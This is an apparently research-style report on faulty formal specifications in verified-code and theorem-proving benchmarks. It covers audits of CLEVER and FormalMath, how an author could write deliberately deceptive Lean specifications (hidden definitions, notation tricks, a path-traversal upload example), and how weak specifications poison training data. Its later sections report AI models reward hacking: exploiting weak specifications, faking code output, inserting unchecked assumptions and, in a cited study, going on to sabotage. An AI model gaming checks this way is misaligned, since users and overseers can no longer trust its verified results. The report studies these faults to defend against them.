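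In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. A variant of the challenge might sort football teams by goal difference, with goals as natural numbers. If one team has scored 3 and conceded 8, and another has scored 3 and conceded 4, their goal differences are −5 and −1, but Lean calculates both as 0. The specification therefore treats the teams as tied and accepts them in either order, so the user can get a wrong league table.

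The same convention can make a true statement false. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from FormalMath, a large collection of mathematical problems in Lean. The problem compares numbers of the form a² + 1 with numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Every number of the first form is also of the second, since b = a + 2 gives the same value. For example, a = 1 and b = 3 both give 2. In Lean's natural numbers, however, 9 − 12 is 0, so b = 3 gives 5 instead. No other b gives 2, so nobody can prove the Lean version.

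In Lean, dividing by zero returns zero, so a specification that uses division can compile and still be wrong. A challenge might ask for the smallest natural number `n` for which `100 / n ≤ 5`, using exact fractions. The answer should be 20, but `n = 0` also meets the condition because `100 / 0` is 0. No natural number is smaller, so the specification accepts only 0. A solver with the right program cannot win, and the user of a winning program gets a useless number.

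### The audit of CLEVER

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. An AI system gets a description in ordinary language and has to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, and then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (*CLEVER*, 2025) wrote the references by hand. Each took an average of 25 minutes to write and another 15 for a colleague to review. They described the references as complete and free of loopholes, unlike those in an earlier benchmark, which were generated automatically and let trivial programs pass.

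Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. Their method resembles Rute's proposal of restating a theorem independently. They had three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, write specifications from the descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof was impossible, the agent had to determine whether one of the specifications contradicted the description or its test cases, or whether both were defensible readings, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample.

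The final verdicts come from Claude's runs, which the researchers inspected. Besides the 80 flawed references, they list 13 problems whose descriptions allow a valid reading different from the reference. Four problems are infeasible because of parts that solvers cannot change. One would require a proof of the Collatz conjecture, another depends on whether infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime, a third has a faulty helper function, and the last lacks a precondition. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted all of them. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose results did not count towards the verdicts, together flagged the reference as wrong in 77 of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper.

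One of the faulty references is an example from CLEVER's own paper. Problem 72 asks whether a list is a palindrome and has a sum no greater than a given limit. Thakur and colleagues first show a correct specification that states exactly this, but reject it because a model could copy the condition into its program. Their replacement requires that if the result is true, the list is a palindrome and its sum is within the limit, and that if either condition fails, the result is false. It never requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies it.

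Sosso and colleagues sorted the errors into 12 types. The most common types are below, along with two rarer ones that involve Lean's default values. Five problems have errors of two types.

| Error | Problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong formula, condition or operation | 21 | The specification picks the smallest prime where the task asks for the largest |
| "And" confused with "if … then" | 15 | No program can meet the specification when the modulus is 0 |
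| Missing parentheses | 12 | A program that should swap upper and lower case can return its input unchanged |
| Missing constraint | 8 | A program can drop duplicates |
| Condition extended to invalid inputs | 7 | A path has to be minimal even against paths of the wrong length |
| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 | Negative scores all become 0 |
| Access past the end of a list or text | 4 | A default character makes the specification impossible for empty text |

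Of the 80 faulty reference specifications, 48 contain mistakes in Lean encoding, which are separate from misunderstandings of the task. Many errors matter only for unusual inputs, such as an empty text or a modulus of 0. A user might never encounter these inputs, but a solver's proof has to cover all of them. If no output can satisfy the specification for even one input, the proof is impossible.

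The faults lowered the scores of AI systems. Under CLEVER's rules, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 problems, compared with one in the original evaluation. According to the audit, Claude wrote valid specifications for 159 problems but could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference. When Sosso and colleagues let it prove its programs against its own valid specifications, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 problems without defects in the fixed parts. The agents judged those specifications valid and the researchers inspected them, but the CLEVER team did not review them. Still, most of the gap between 59 and 151 seems to come from the benchmark.

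Some faults also led to false successes. Claude proved programs correct against 104 of the reference specifications, and 34 of those specifications were flawed. The shares were similar for GPT-5.4 (33 of 105) and Kimi (24 of 77), so about a third of the completed proofs established something other than what the description asked for. Some of those programs may still be correct, since a correct program can also satisfy a weak specification.

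Claude's attempts to prove programs exposed the error in 44 of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper. Claude most often missed errors that weakened the specification. It completed a proof for 13 of the 17 problems with such errors, compared with 21 of the other 64. A platform should expect the same pattern in solvers' complaints, because solvers have a reason to report a challenge they cannot win, but someone who won with a valid proof may never notice that the specification was weak.

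Comparing a specification with an independent version can also miss errors. CLEVER's equivalence test accepts any two specifications that no program can meet, since both are false for every program. Claude passed the test this way on two problems.

Other methods find fewer errors in the same references. Feng and colleagues tested them with randomly generated inputs and outputs and flagged 18 of the 161 (11 percent), 16 of them for weak postconditions. In VERINA, another Lean benchmark of verified code, they used an AI prover as well as tests and found problems in 16 of 189 specifications (8.5 percent). The VERINA team acknowledged and addressed 15 of these.

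### Errors in mathematical benchmarks

Lean users have written many more statements about mathematics than about programs, and the same errors occur there. A *misformalization* is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the informal statement behind it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, five benchmarks that researchers use to test AI provers. They divide the faults into three groups:

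- Fidelity faults arise in translation. The formal statement may omit a condition, distort one, use the wrong kind of number, or run into one of Lean's conventions.
- Evaluation loopholes let a prover score without a proper proof, for example by using an axiom.
- Maintenance faults include errors in the source problem, changes in Lean's libraries, and competing copies of a benchmark with different corrections.

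One example from FormalMath contains a precondition that is never true. The original problem is about a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose indices divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits the requirement that n be positive. In Lean, 0 has an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies the precondition, so a prover can derive the conclusion from the contradiction without any number theory.

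The researchers ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. The largest groups were possible divisions by zero (1,518) and subtractions that might stop at zero (796). Most findings are only warnings, because the check could not rule out the dangerous case. On ProverBench, a language model dismissed about 35 percent of the warnings as false alarms.

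For 398 findings, a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample or a contradictory hypothesis, proves that something is wrong. This total needs care because half of the certified findings concern ProverBench statements that use axioms, and some benchmarks appear in several versions, so the same error can count more than once. The full version of FormalMath gives a cleaner figure of 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per hundred. That is a minimum, because the checks cannot detect a statement that is internally consistent but describes the wrong problem.

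To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing weakened statements in ProofNet instead reduced the provers' success rates. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is little evidence that a benchmark's statements are sound.

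### Programs verified against very little

A proof can also be valid because it establishes almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three points, called surfaces, at which verified code can fail. The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose postconditions do not refer to the separate specification. Or the postconditions may refer to a specification that fails to capture the requirement.

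Researchers reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a Dafny program that is then compiled to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval. Of the accepted programs, 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function from the specification. On two other sets of problems, the figures were 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

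The 1.9 percent understates how many programs had a meaningful guarantee. The test checks for a name, so it misses a good postcondition written out in full and counts a named condition that is always true. But 94.7 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the output was correct. Vempaty and colleagues blame the measure rather than the method, whose prompt never asked for postconditions.

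A platform that checks submissions against its published theorems largely avoids this problem, because the solver cannot leave a theorem out. The problem can still occur if the author publishes no useful theorem, and the platform is still exposed to the third kind of failure. Vempaty and colleagues measured this third kind with their own system, VCG. In VCG, AI agents write both the specification and the code, and every accepted component has to refer to the specification. Among fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed on the LeetCode part of VeriContest.

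A verified program can fail a test even when its specification is right, for example because the translation from Dafny to Rust or the test itself is faulty. A program can also pass with a poor specification. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535 also met the benchmark's full criteria, which include checks on the precondition and postcondition. The failure rates of 11.5 and 14.8 percent therefore roughly indicate how often a verified program misses the intent, but they are poor evidence of how many specifications are faulty.

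### How many errors to expect from careful contributors

Other recent projects report rates close to those Feng and colleagues found. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on training models to write specifications, one of the researchers reviewed 300 reference problems by hand. The project confirmed errors in 22 of them (7.3 percent), including one that the review missed and a proof attempt exposed. Easy problems had a higher error rate (9.7 percent) than hard ones (5.5 percent), so a platform can't avoid these errors by accepting only easy challenges.

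*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) covers AI-written specifications for C programs. Of 298 programs that the verifier accepted, an automatic check rejected 51 (17 percent) because the specification omitted or contradicted part of the requirement. A human auditor who had not seen the results agreed with nearly all of the check's decisions.

Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of VeriContest's 1,006 specifications, or 13 percent. An AI agent had drafted most of them, and at least two experts reviewed each. The experts' main review found 45 of the errors, tests with deliberately wrong outputs exposed another 60, and further manual checks found the remaining 27. In one case, a function was supposed to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number was absent. The specification also allowed it to return −9 and −8, because it didn't exclude other negative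 numbers.

CLEVER's rate of 50 percent is far higher, at least partly because the methods differed. The audit compared each reference with independently written ones and counted errors on inputs as rare as a modulus of 0. CLEVER had complete correctness proofs for only four of its problems, while VeriContest has one for every problem, written for code that the original site had accepted. Such a proof rules out an unsatisfiable specification. CLEVER also avoided specifications that a model could copy, which led to indirect formulations like the one for problem 72.

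A platform should therefore expect at least one in ten specifications from careful, honest contributors to be faulty. The rates near 10 percent come from specialists who had colleagues to check their work, and most contributors to an open platform will have less experience and less help. If contributors write directly in Lean and publish without proving that any program meets the specification, and if errors on rare inputs are counted, the rate could approach CLEVER's one in two. At these rates, a site with 1,000 challenges would have between 100 and 500 faulty ones even if no contributor tried to deceive solvers.

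## Specifications written to deceive

An author can also write a faulty specification on purpose. It compiles like any other, and the fault does not stand out because even careful, honest authors get at least one specification in ten wrong.

Earlier bounty schemes mostly avoided this danger because the people who paid for proofs also chose the statements. Thomas Hales's Flyspeck project, which checked his proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, paid outside contributors cash bounties to prove around 700 lemmas that the project had stated in advance. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), warned that a contributor might exploit a back door in the proof assistant for pay or recognition. On an open platform, a stranger can seek the same rewards by writing a deceptive statement.

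### What an author could gain

Suppose a challenge offers $500 for a program that finds the shortest delivery route through a list of towns. The specification requires a valid route that is no longer than any other valid route. But the author has defined "valid" so that a route must visit the towns in the order of the list. That leaves only one valid route, so a program that returns its input unchanged passes. The author claims the bounty from a second account with one line of code, while solvers who trust the description work for weeks on a hard problem.

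An author who funded the whole bounty only gets their own money back, so the trick makes a profit only if other users or the site have added to the bounty. Another solver might also find the gap first. To prevent this, the author could make the specification accept any output that contains a text with a particular cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to reverse. Other solvers could then notice the gap but not use it.

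An author who wants work without paying for it can publish an unsatisfiable specification. Say a company needs a program that reads a certain file format, and its specification lists ten theorems, one of which no program can satisfy when the file is empty. A solver writes the program, proves the other nine theorems, and posts the code on a forum to ask for help with the tenth. The company takes the code and keeps the bounty. This works only if the author can see unfinished attempts.

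On a site with a leaderboard, a contributor may write a deceptive specification to help friends gain points. A challenge called "Sort a list in n log n steps" is easier than it sounds if the formal specification doesn't limit running time. The contributor's friends can submit insertion sort and collect the points for a fast algorithm. A company could post similar challenges so that it can advertise how many hard problems its AI model has solved.

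The most harmful motive is to get a flawed program into use. Suppose a website lets visitors upload files, and a challenge asks for a function that turns a visitor's file name into a path inside the folder `uploads`. The specification requires only that the path begin with `uploads/`. The path `uploads/../settings` qualifies, but `..` refers to the parent folder, so the file ends up outside `uploads`. A function that simply puts `uploads/` in front of the file name can therefore be proved to meet the specification, even though it lets an attacker overwrite other files. Users who see the word "verified" have less reason to look for the flaw, and AI models trained on accepted solutions may learn it.

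### Where the gap can hide

In the route challenge, the gap is hidden in a custom definition. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own proof checkers, warns of declarations that are logically sound but designed to fool a human. One of its examples is an adversary who changes a definition so far down that no referee will examine it. A comment above the definition can help the adversary by describing what the definition ought to require. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a survey of deceptive code for a US defence research institute, quotes a contest organiser who found it easier to skip over code with a good comment above it.

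Notation can hide a gap even from someone who reads every line of the theorem. In Lean, the meaning of `≤` depends on the type of the values being compared, and authors can supply their own meaning for their own types. They can also define an operator and set its precedence so that a formula groups differently from how most people would read it. Some characters look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a", so two different definitions can seem to have the same name. Lean's manual advises anyone in doubt about a theorem to look especially at custom notation and type classes, the mechanism that gives symbols their meaning for each type. It adds that some external checkers can print statements in a raw form unaffected by the source file's notation.

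An author can hide a faulty definition in an imported helper library that they also wrote. The challenge file itself may then be ten lines long and look complete.

A contributor can deceive readers without hiding anything in the formal text, by writing a description that promises more than the text requires. In the upload challenge, every symbol has its usual meaning and every definition is correct, but the specification omits the requirement that the file stay inside the folder.

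Code that runs during the build gives an author the most freedom. A metaprogram in the challenge file can generate the theorem's statement, so it could produce a sound one on a reviewer's computer and a faulty one on the platform's. It could also attack the solver directly, for example by copying an unfinished solution.

A submission checker cannot detect any of these gaps, because it takes the challenge file as the standard and doesn't read the description. If the author redefines addition, the solver has to use the altered version, and Comparator rejects a solution that restores the normal one. Comparator's sandbox doesn't protect a solver who builds the challenge on their own computer, and Comparator still uses whatever statement the build code generated.

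### How to tell what a theorem states

Computer scientists described this problem long before open platforms existed. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined receiving computer files that supposedly contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He separated two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a valid derivation in the given logic, which a simple, independent program can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what the sender claims. No machine can answer the second question, because the sender's claim is informal.

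Pollack argued that readers can skip most of the proof, but need to read the statement, any unproved assumptions, and every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. He thought this was no harder than the corresponding part of believing a conventional proof.

That is plausible for Fermat's Last Theorem, since mathematicians know what it should state and its few definitions are standard, but less so for a new coding challenge. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened, Timothy Chow distinguished proofs of well-known conjectures from proofs of some "random" lemma in a preprint. He wrote that even if the preprint's author is cooperative, an average referee will find it very hard to ensure that the Lean theorem matches the one in the text. Most coding challenges are more like the random lemma, and their authors may not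 be cooperative.

Pollack also pointed out that people read text on a screen, while the checker works on an internal structure. If readers don't understand how the two correspond, they have no reason to believe anything the checker reports. Freek Wiedijk turned this concern into a test in 2012. As Kubota summarised it on a mailing list for Isabelle users, a system is *Pollack-consistent* if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. A system that fails the test is *Pollack-inconsistent* and can display something different from what it proved.

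Adams gives an example in HOL Light, the proof assistant that Flyspeck mainly used. HOL Light writes "for all" as `!` and "there exists" as `?`, and it lets a program create a variable with any name. Adams named a variable `!y. y` and proved that some number `x` equals it, which is trivially true. HOL Light displays the theorem as `?x. !y. y = x`, which any user would read as "there is a number that every number equals". If HOL Light reads that line back, it builds the false statement instead of the one it proved.

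A system that printed "true" as "false", and swapped them back when reading, would pass Wiedijk's test but mislead its users. Kubota therefore recommended combining the test with Adams's requirement of *faithfulness*, that the display correctly represent the internal formula. Adams designed the proof assistant HOL Zero with an unambiguous display and offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic or its display. Lean, by contrast, lets users change its syntax and how it prints formulas. *Future work and open issues*, a chapter of the same guide to type checking, lists better Pollack-consistency as work still to do.

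Adams proposed *proof auditing*, in which an independent expert transfers a finished proof to a trusted system and examines the display settings, the axioms, the final statement and all the definitions behind it there. Adams tried this on the main part of Flyspeck, about 450,000 lines of proof script. He had been involved in the project, so he did not call it a proper audit.

The final statement takes only a few lines. It limits how many spheres of radius 1 can have their centres inside a large ball of radius r. The limit is πr³/√18, or about 0.74r³, plus an error term that matters less as r grows. A separate definition, `packing`, requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart, so that the spheres don't overlap.

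If someone had written 3 instead of 2 in the definition of `packing`, the theorem would be far easier to prove. Spheres of radius 1.5 around the same centres would not overlap, so comparing their volume with the ball's would limit the number of centres to about 0.30r³. This short argument would prove a theorem still called `the_kepler_conjecture`, while Flyspeck's proof of the real one took about 20 person-years. Adams checked `packing` and found it correct, but left other definitions, such as those of distance and of the ball, for a full audit.

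Adams also showed that careful reading may not help much. He changed an exponent in one Flyspeck lemma from 2 to 4, which made it false, and got HOL Light to accept a proof. The proof called a function named `eval`, which could turn almost anything into a theorem. The same name appears more than 30 times elsewhere in the project for unrelated purposes. Adams printed the altered script in his paper and revealed the change only later. Modern checkers prevent this trick by examining the finished proof rather than the script, but a person still has to read the specification.

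### The Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest (2015) asked programmers to write a short C program that would deceive its readers. The program, written for nuclear inspectors, had to compare the radiation from a warhead with a reference pattern and return yes or no. It also had to return yes for a fake warhead under conditions that the inspected country could arrange, while still looking trustworthy to other programmers. Entries earned more points if the bug, once discovered, was "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error".

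One runner-up, Josh Lospinoso, wrote `sinf` instead of `isinf` in one of his error checks. In C, `isinf` tests whether a number is infinite, and `sinf` calculates a sine. C treats any number other than 0 as "true", and a sine is rarely exactly 0, so the check nearly always passes. The judges called the bug a straightforward typo.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, about a third of which used the same trick with undefined numbers. Most of these missed the shortlist, some because they divided without first checking for zero, which experienced C programmers notice. Two other entries misbehaved only if someone changed the number of processors available to the program. A metaprogram that generates different statements on different computers would work similarly.

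The winner, Linus Åkesson, writes in *Faking Fissile Material* that the contest's aim was a program that would pass a code review and whose hidden behaviour could be explained away as a bug. He put the decisive line in a separate file. Wheeler recounts that this line redefined a type of number to take up eight bytes instead of the usual four. Only some parts of the program included the file, so one part passed on eight-byte numbers and another read each of them as two four-byte numbers. An author writing in Lean can also put the important line where few people look, in an imported definition.

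A deceptive specification is in one way easier to write than an underhanded program. Contestants had to include a faulty line and make it look innocent, while the author of the upload challenge only has to leave out a requirement. It is harder in another way, because solvers have to study the specification closely to prove anything about it, and one of them may notice the gap.

### Documented cases

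The known attacks on sites for verified proofs came from solvers. In December 2025, Rute wrote that adversarial behaviour had not yet been much of a problem, apart from the blockchain bounties. He did mention one trick that involves the statement, in which someone who claims a result makes the theorem vacuous by putting contradictory assumptions before it. Niels Voss replied with a list of earlier incidents, including hidden proofs of `False`, the attacks on the Arena and TheoremMarketplace, and a DeepSeek model whose proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. These incidents all involved faulty proofs or checkers, not an author who had rigged a challenge for others to solve.

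This is only weak evidence that authors are honest. TheoremMarketplace's bounties were in play money, so an author had little to gain from deception. A successful deception would also look like an ordinary mistake, so nobody would record it as an attack.

In a clearer case from ordinary software, Wheeler reports that an attacker tried in 2003 to insert a malicious change into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The change used `=`, which assigns a value, where a reader would expect `==`, which compares two values. Programmers often make that mistake by accident.

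### Deception or honest mistake

Wheeler found that many deceptive programs copy errors that programmers already make. A dishonest challenge author can likewise leave out parentheses, write "and" instead of "if … then", or omit a condition on duplicates. All three errors also occur in CLEVER's reference specifications.

Honest errors are so common that a fault alone is weak evidence of deception. Suppose a site has 1,000 challenges, of which 10 are deceptive. If 10 percent of the other 990 are faulty by accident, the site has 109 faulty challenges, and about 9 percent of them are deceptive. If half of the 990 are faulty, as in CLEVER, the share falls to 2 percent. Banning the author of every faulty challenge would therefore punish between 10 and 50 honest mistakes for each deceptive challenge, and would discourage authors from admitting mistakes.

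Adams advised auditors to assume malicious intent and not to argue that an innocent error is improbable. This is good advice for reviewing a specification, because the reviewer has to find the gap whatever its cause, but bad advice for punishing authors, since most people who submit faulty specifications will have meant no harm.

The better evidence of intent is usually outside the specification. A platform can check whether an account linked to the author claimed the bounty, how soon it did so, and whether the author ignored reports of the fault. But a few ways of hiding a fault are suspicious in themselves. For example, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a challenge file to generate a different theorem on the platform's computer than on a reviewer's.

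An author's record is of limited help in identifying deception. If honest authors get 10 percent of their specifications wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of five faulty challenges in a row is 1 in 100,000. At CLEVER's error rate, it is 1 in 32. Errors are often not independent, because a beginner who misunderstands Lean's natural numbers will repeat the same mistake. A dishonest author can also escape a bad record by opening a new account.

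A platform can remove the profit from deceptive specifications without deciding who is lying. When someone shows that a specification is faulty, the platform can withdraw the challenge, cancel the points, return other people's contributions to the bounty, and warn users of the accepted code. Honest authors lose little under this rule, while dishonest authors lose what they hoped to gain if somebody finds the fault in time. Dishonest authors can then try again with almost nothing to lose, unless they have put down a deposit. The platform should ban authors only when it has separate evidence that they intended to deceive.

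## Wrong specifications as poisoned training data

Withdrawing a faulty challenge does not change a model already trained on it. GasStationManager built the Arena to produce training data, so a wrong specification there can affect software whose users have never heard of the platform. Security researchers call it *data poisoning* when someone places examples in training data to change what a model learns. An honest mistake can have the same effect as a planted one, because the training data does not include the author's motive.

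### From the platform into a model

For each accepted solution, the platform stores the description, specification, code and proof together in a record marked "verified". In the record for the upload challenge, a correct proof accompanies code that lets visitors write files outside the folder `uploads`. A developer who downloads 50,000 such records cannot tell from the label that this one is unsafe.

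Developers of AI provers already build training sets in a similar way. For the prover in *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025), AI models translated mathematics problems into formal statements. The developers kept those that a proof assistant accepted and language models judged faithful, had another model prove them, and trained on the results. Only the language models' judgement could keep a misformalization out of the training set.

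In *supervised training*, a model learns to reproduce example texts. Training on the upload record teaches it to answer a request for a safe upload path with the weak specification and the unsafe code. A user who later asks the model for verified upload code could get code with the same flaw, along with a valid proof.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a challenge, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is the checker's verdict, an attempt that exploits the gap in the specification gets the same reward as one that solves the challenge as described. Training then does not use the stored code and proof, so replacing them with better ones would not help.

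A developer can also use the records to compare models. The unsafe upload program then counts as a success, and the developer may pick the model that writes more programs like it.

### Why the checker's verdict is a poor filter

The usual way to clean such data is to keep only what the checker accepts. This removes unsatisfiable specifications, since nobody can solve them, but it keeps the weak ones and can even increase their share.

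To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a platform has 1,000 challenges, of which 900 are sound, 60 are weak and 40 are unsatisfiable. Solvers complete 30 percent of the sound challenges and 90 percent of the weak ones, which are easier to prove. The filtered data contains 270 sound records and 54 weak ones, so the weak share rises from 6 to 17 percent. If solvers improve and complete 90 percent of the sound challenges too, the weak share falls back to about 6 percent.

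The audit of CLEVER resembles the second case. Claude completed proofs for most of the problems with weakened specifications, but also for 70 of the 80 problems without a faulty reference or helper. The filter therefore does the most damage on problems that are hard for current solvers, which are also the ones developers most want to train on.

The bias is worse when an AI model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code and rewarded it when Dafny verified the result. The model learned to write weak specifications that passed trivially. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that a vacuous specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that fails, so it gave no reward for vacuous conditions such as `ensures true`. *AlphaVerus* (2024), an earlier system that improved by generating its own verified Rust programs, needed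 a separate critique step to filter out trivial and misaligned ones. Blocking `ensures true` is easy, but the upload specification would pass that test because it does require something.

### How a weak specification misdirects reinforcement learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

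A model makes 100 attempts at the sorting challenge without its permutation theorem (the numbers are again invented). It writes a real sorting function in 90 of them and a program that returns the empty list in the other 10. Even a correct function gets no reward without a finished proof, and the model finishes the proof for 18 of the 90. The proof for the empty list is much easier, and the model finishes it in 9 of the 10 attempts. The average reward is 0.27 across all attempts, 0.2 for the real sorting functions and 0.9 for the empty lists, so on balance training moves the model away from sorting. If the developer instead saved the 27 accepted programs for supervised training, a third of them would return the empty list.

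Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a general rule for this kind of training. Let J be the share of correct attempts that the checker rewards minus the share of incorrect attempts that it rewards. If p is the probability of an incorrect attempt, then in their simplified model it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, incorrect attempts die out. If it is negative, they take over. In the sorting example J is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The formula also implies that an exploit the model rarely tries spreads slowly at first, because p² is then tiny, and that one it never tries cannot spread. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with random errors added to the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J as predicted. The example leaves out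 one thing that could rescue it, which is that the model may also get better at proving real sorting functions.

Random errors are the easier case, because a model can't learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers. A perfect checker was available for this task, and they made it faulty in different ways.

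| Fault in the checker | Result of training |
| --- | --- |
| Moderate rate of random errors | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

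The model mostly kept its correct reasoning in the "Certainly" case and added the word at the start, but in the "python" case it learned to write Python-like code and then make up the output. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and training that began with a very low rate of false acceptances could still end in collapse. So a platform can't conclude that its data is safe just because few solutions currently exploit a gap.

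*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, similarly concludes that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. It also reports milder results. In one study, wrong answers drawn from the model's own mistakes made up 10 percent of the reference answers and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks. In another, tests that let wrong programs through raised the training reward but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points.

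Going by these figures, unrelated honest mistakes in one specification out of ten might do only modest harm. But a formal specification is easier to exploit than a hidden set of tests, since the solver has to read it closely to prove anything. Different authors also make similar mistakes. If many of them leave out the permutation condition, a solver can pass many challenges by returning an empty list.

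When a specification is unsatisfiable, every honest attempt earns the same low reward, so the model learns nothing and the computation is wasted. The greater danger is that the model starts to attack the checker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such attacks succeeded most readily when rewards for honest attempts were scarce. The model that Ma and colleagues caught inserting an unchecked assumption was also working on a specification that no program could meet.

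### A model trained on weak Dafny specifications

The closest real case is Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications and tested it on 265 others. A solution earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it altered the specification. During training, the average reward on the test problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

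Tan then read the model's solutions to five test problems that the system had logged throughout. The specification for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another specification included a helper function that calculated the area the program was supposed to find, and the model called that function. Tan named this behaviour *specification hacking*.

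For a second run, Tan started with all 2,334 Dafny problems in the larger benchmark that supplied the first set. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each problem's difficulty, how faithful its specification was and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 problems. The reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

The difference between the two runs does not measure how much of the first score came from exploits, because the filter also removed the easiest problems, the second set drew on more sources, and the answer format changed. Tan also didn't test whether the first model had become worse at problems with sound specifications. But the thesis shows a model collecting rewards from weak specifications without changing them. Ma and colleagues' comparison would not have caught this, because it takes the published specification as given.

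Some researchers worry about wider effects. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learned to cheat in coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. It is unclear whether weak specifications would have the same effect. A model may not learn anything about cheating from returning 0 when the specification asks for any non-negative number, especially if the description is missing or vague.

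### Faults in shared training environments and benchmarks

Training data for ordinary code has the same problem, with tests in place of specifications. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined solutions that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding model. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4 percent gave a different answer on a case mentioned in the problem description. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes and the remaining differences to be harmless or unclear. In a second public training set, the figure was 5.4 percent. No human checked these labels, and two other AI reviews of the first set put the rate between 6.4 and 10.5 percent.

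One wrong fix special-cased the exact path that the test used. Another removed security checks from a login service. A model trained on it, or on the upload program, would learn to write unsafe code that passes.

Environments that outsiders publish for reinforcement learning also contain plainer faults. During its training run, the Avalon-M1 team made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some open environments revealed the answer, for example through the project's version history. Others had empty problem statements, and one lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed. The team had audited the environments beforehand, but wrote that the real test came when increasingly capable models tried to maximise their reward.

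*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when told to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, found exploits in 409 of them (22 percent). Models cheat less often when nobody asks them to. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), an AI judge reviewed 500 successful runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks and classed 24 (4.8 percent) as exploits. Without those runs, the model's score would have been 66.9 percent instead of 70.2 percent.

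Such exploits can also distort comparisons between models. Rajan examined the results of 134 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real Python projects. The systems solved tasks with exploitable tests 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap seems to arise because exploitable tasks are easier to pass. Formal benchmarks are also affected, as the false successes on CLEVER show.

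### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

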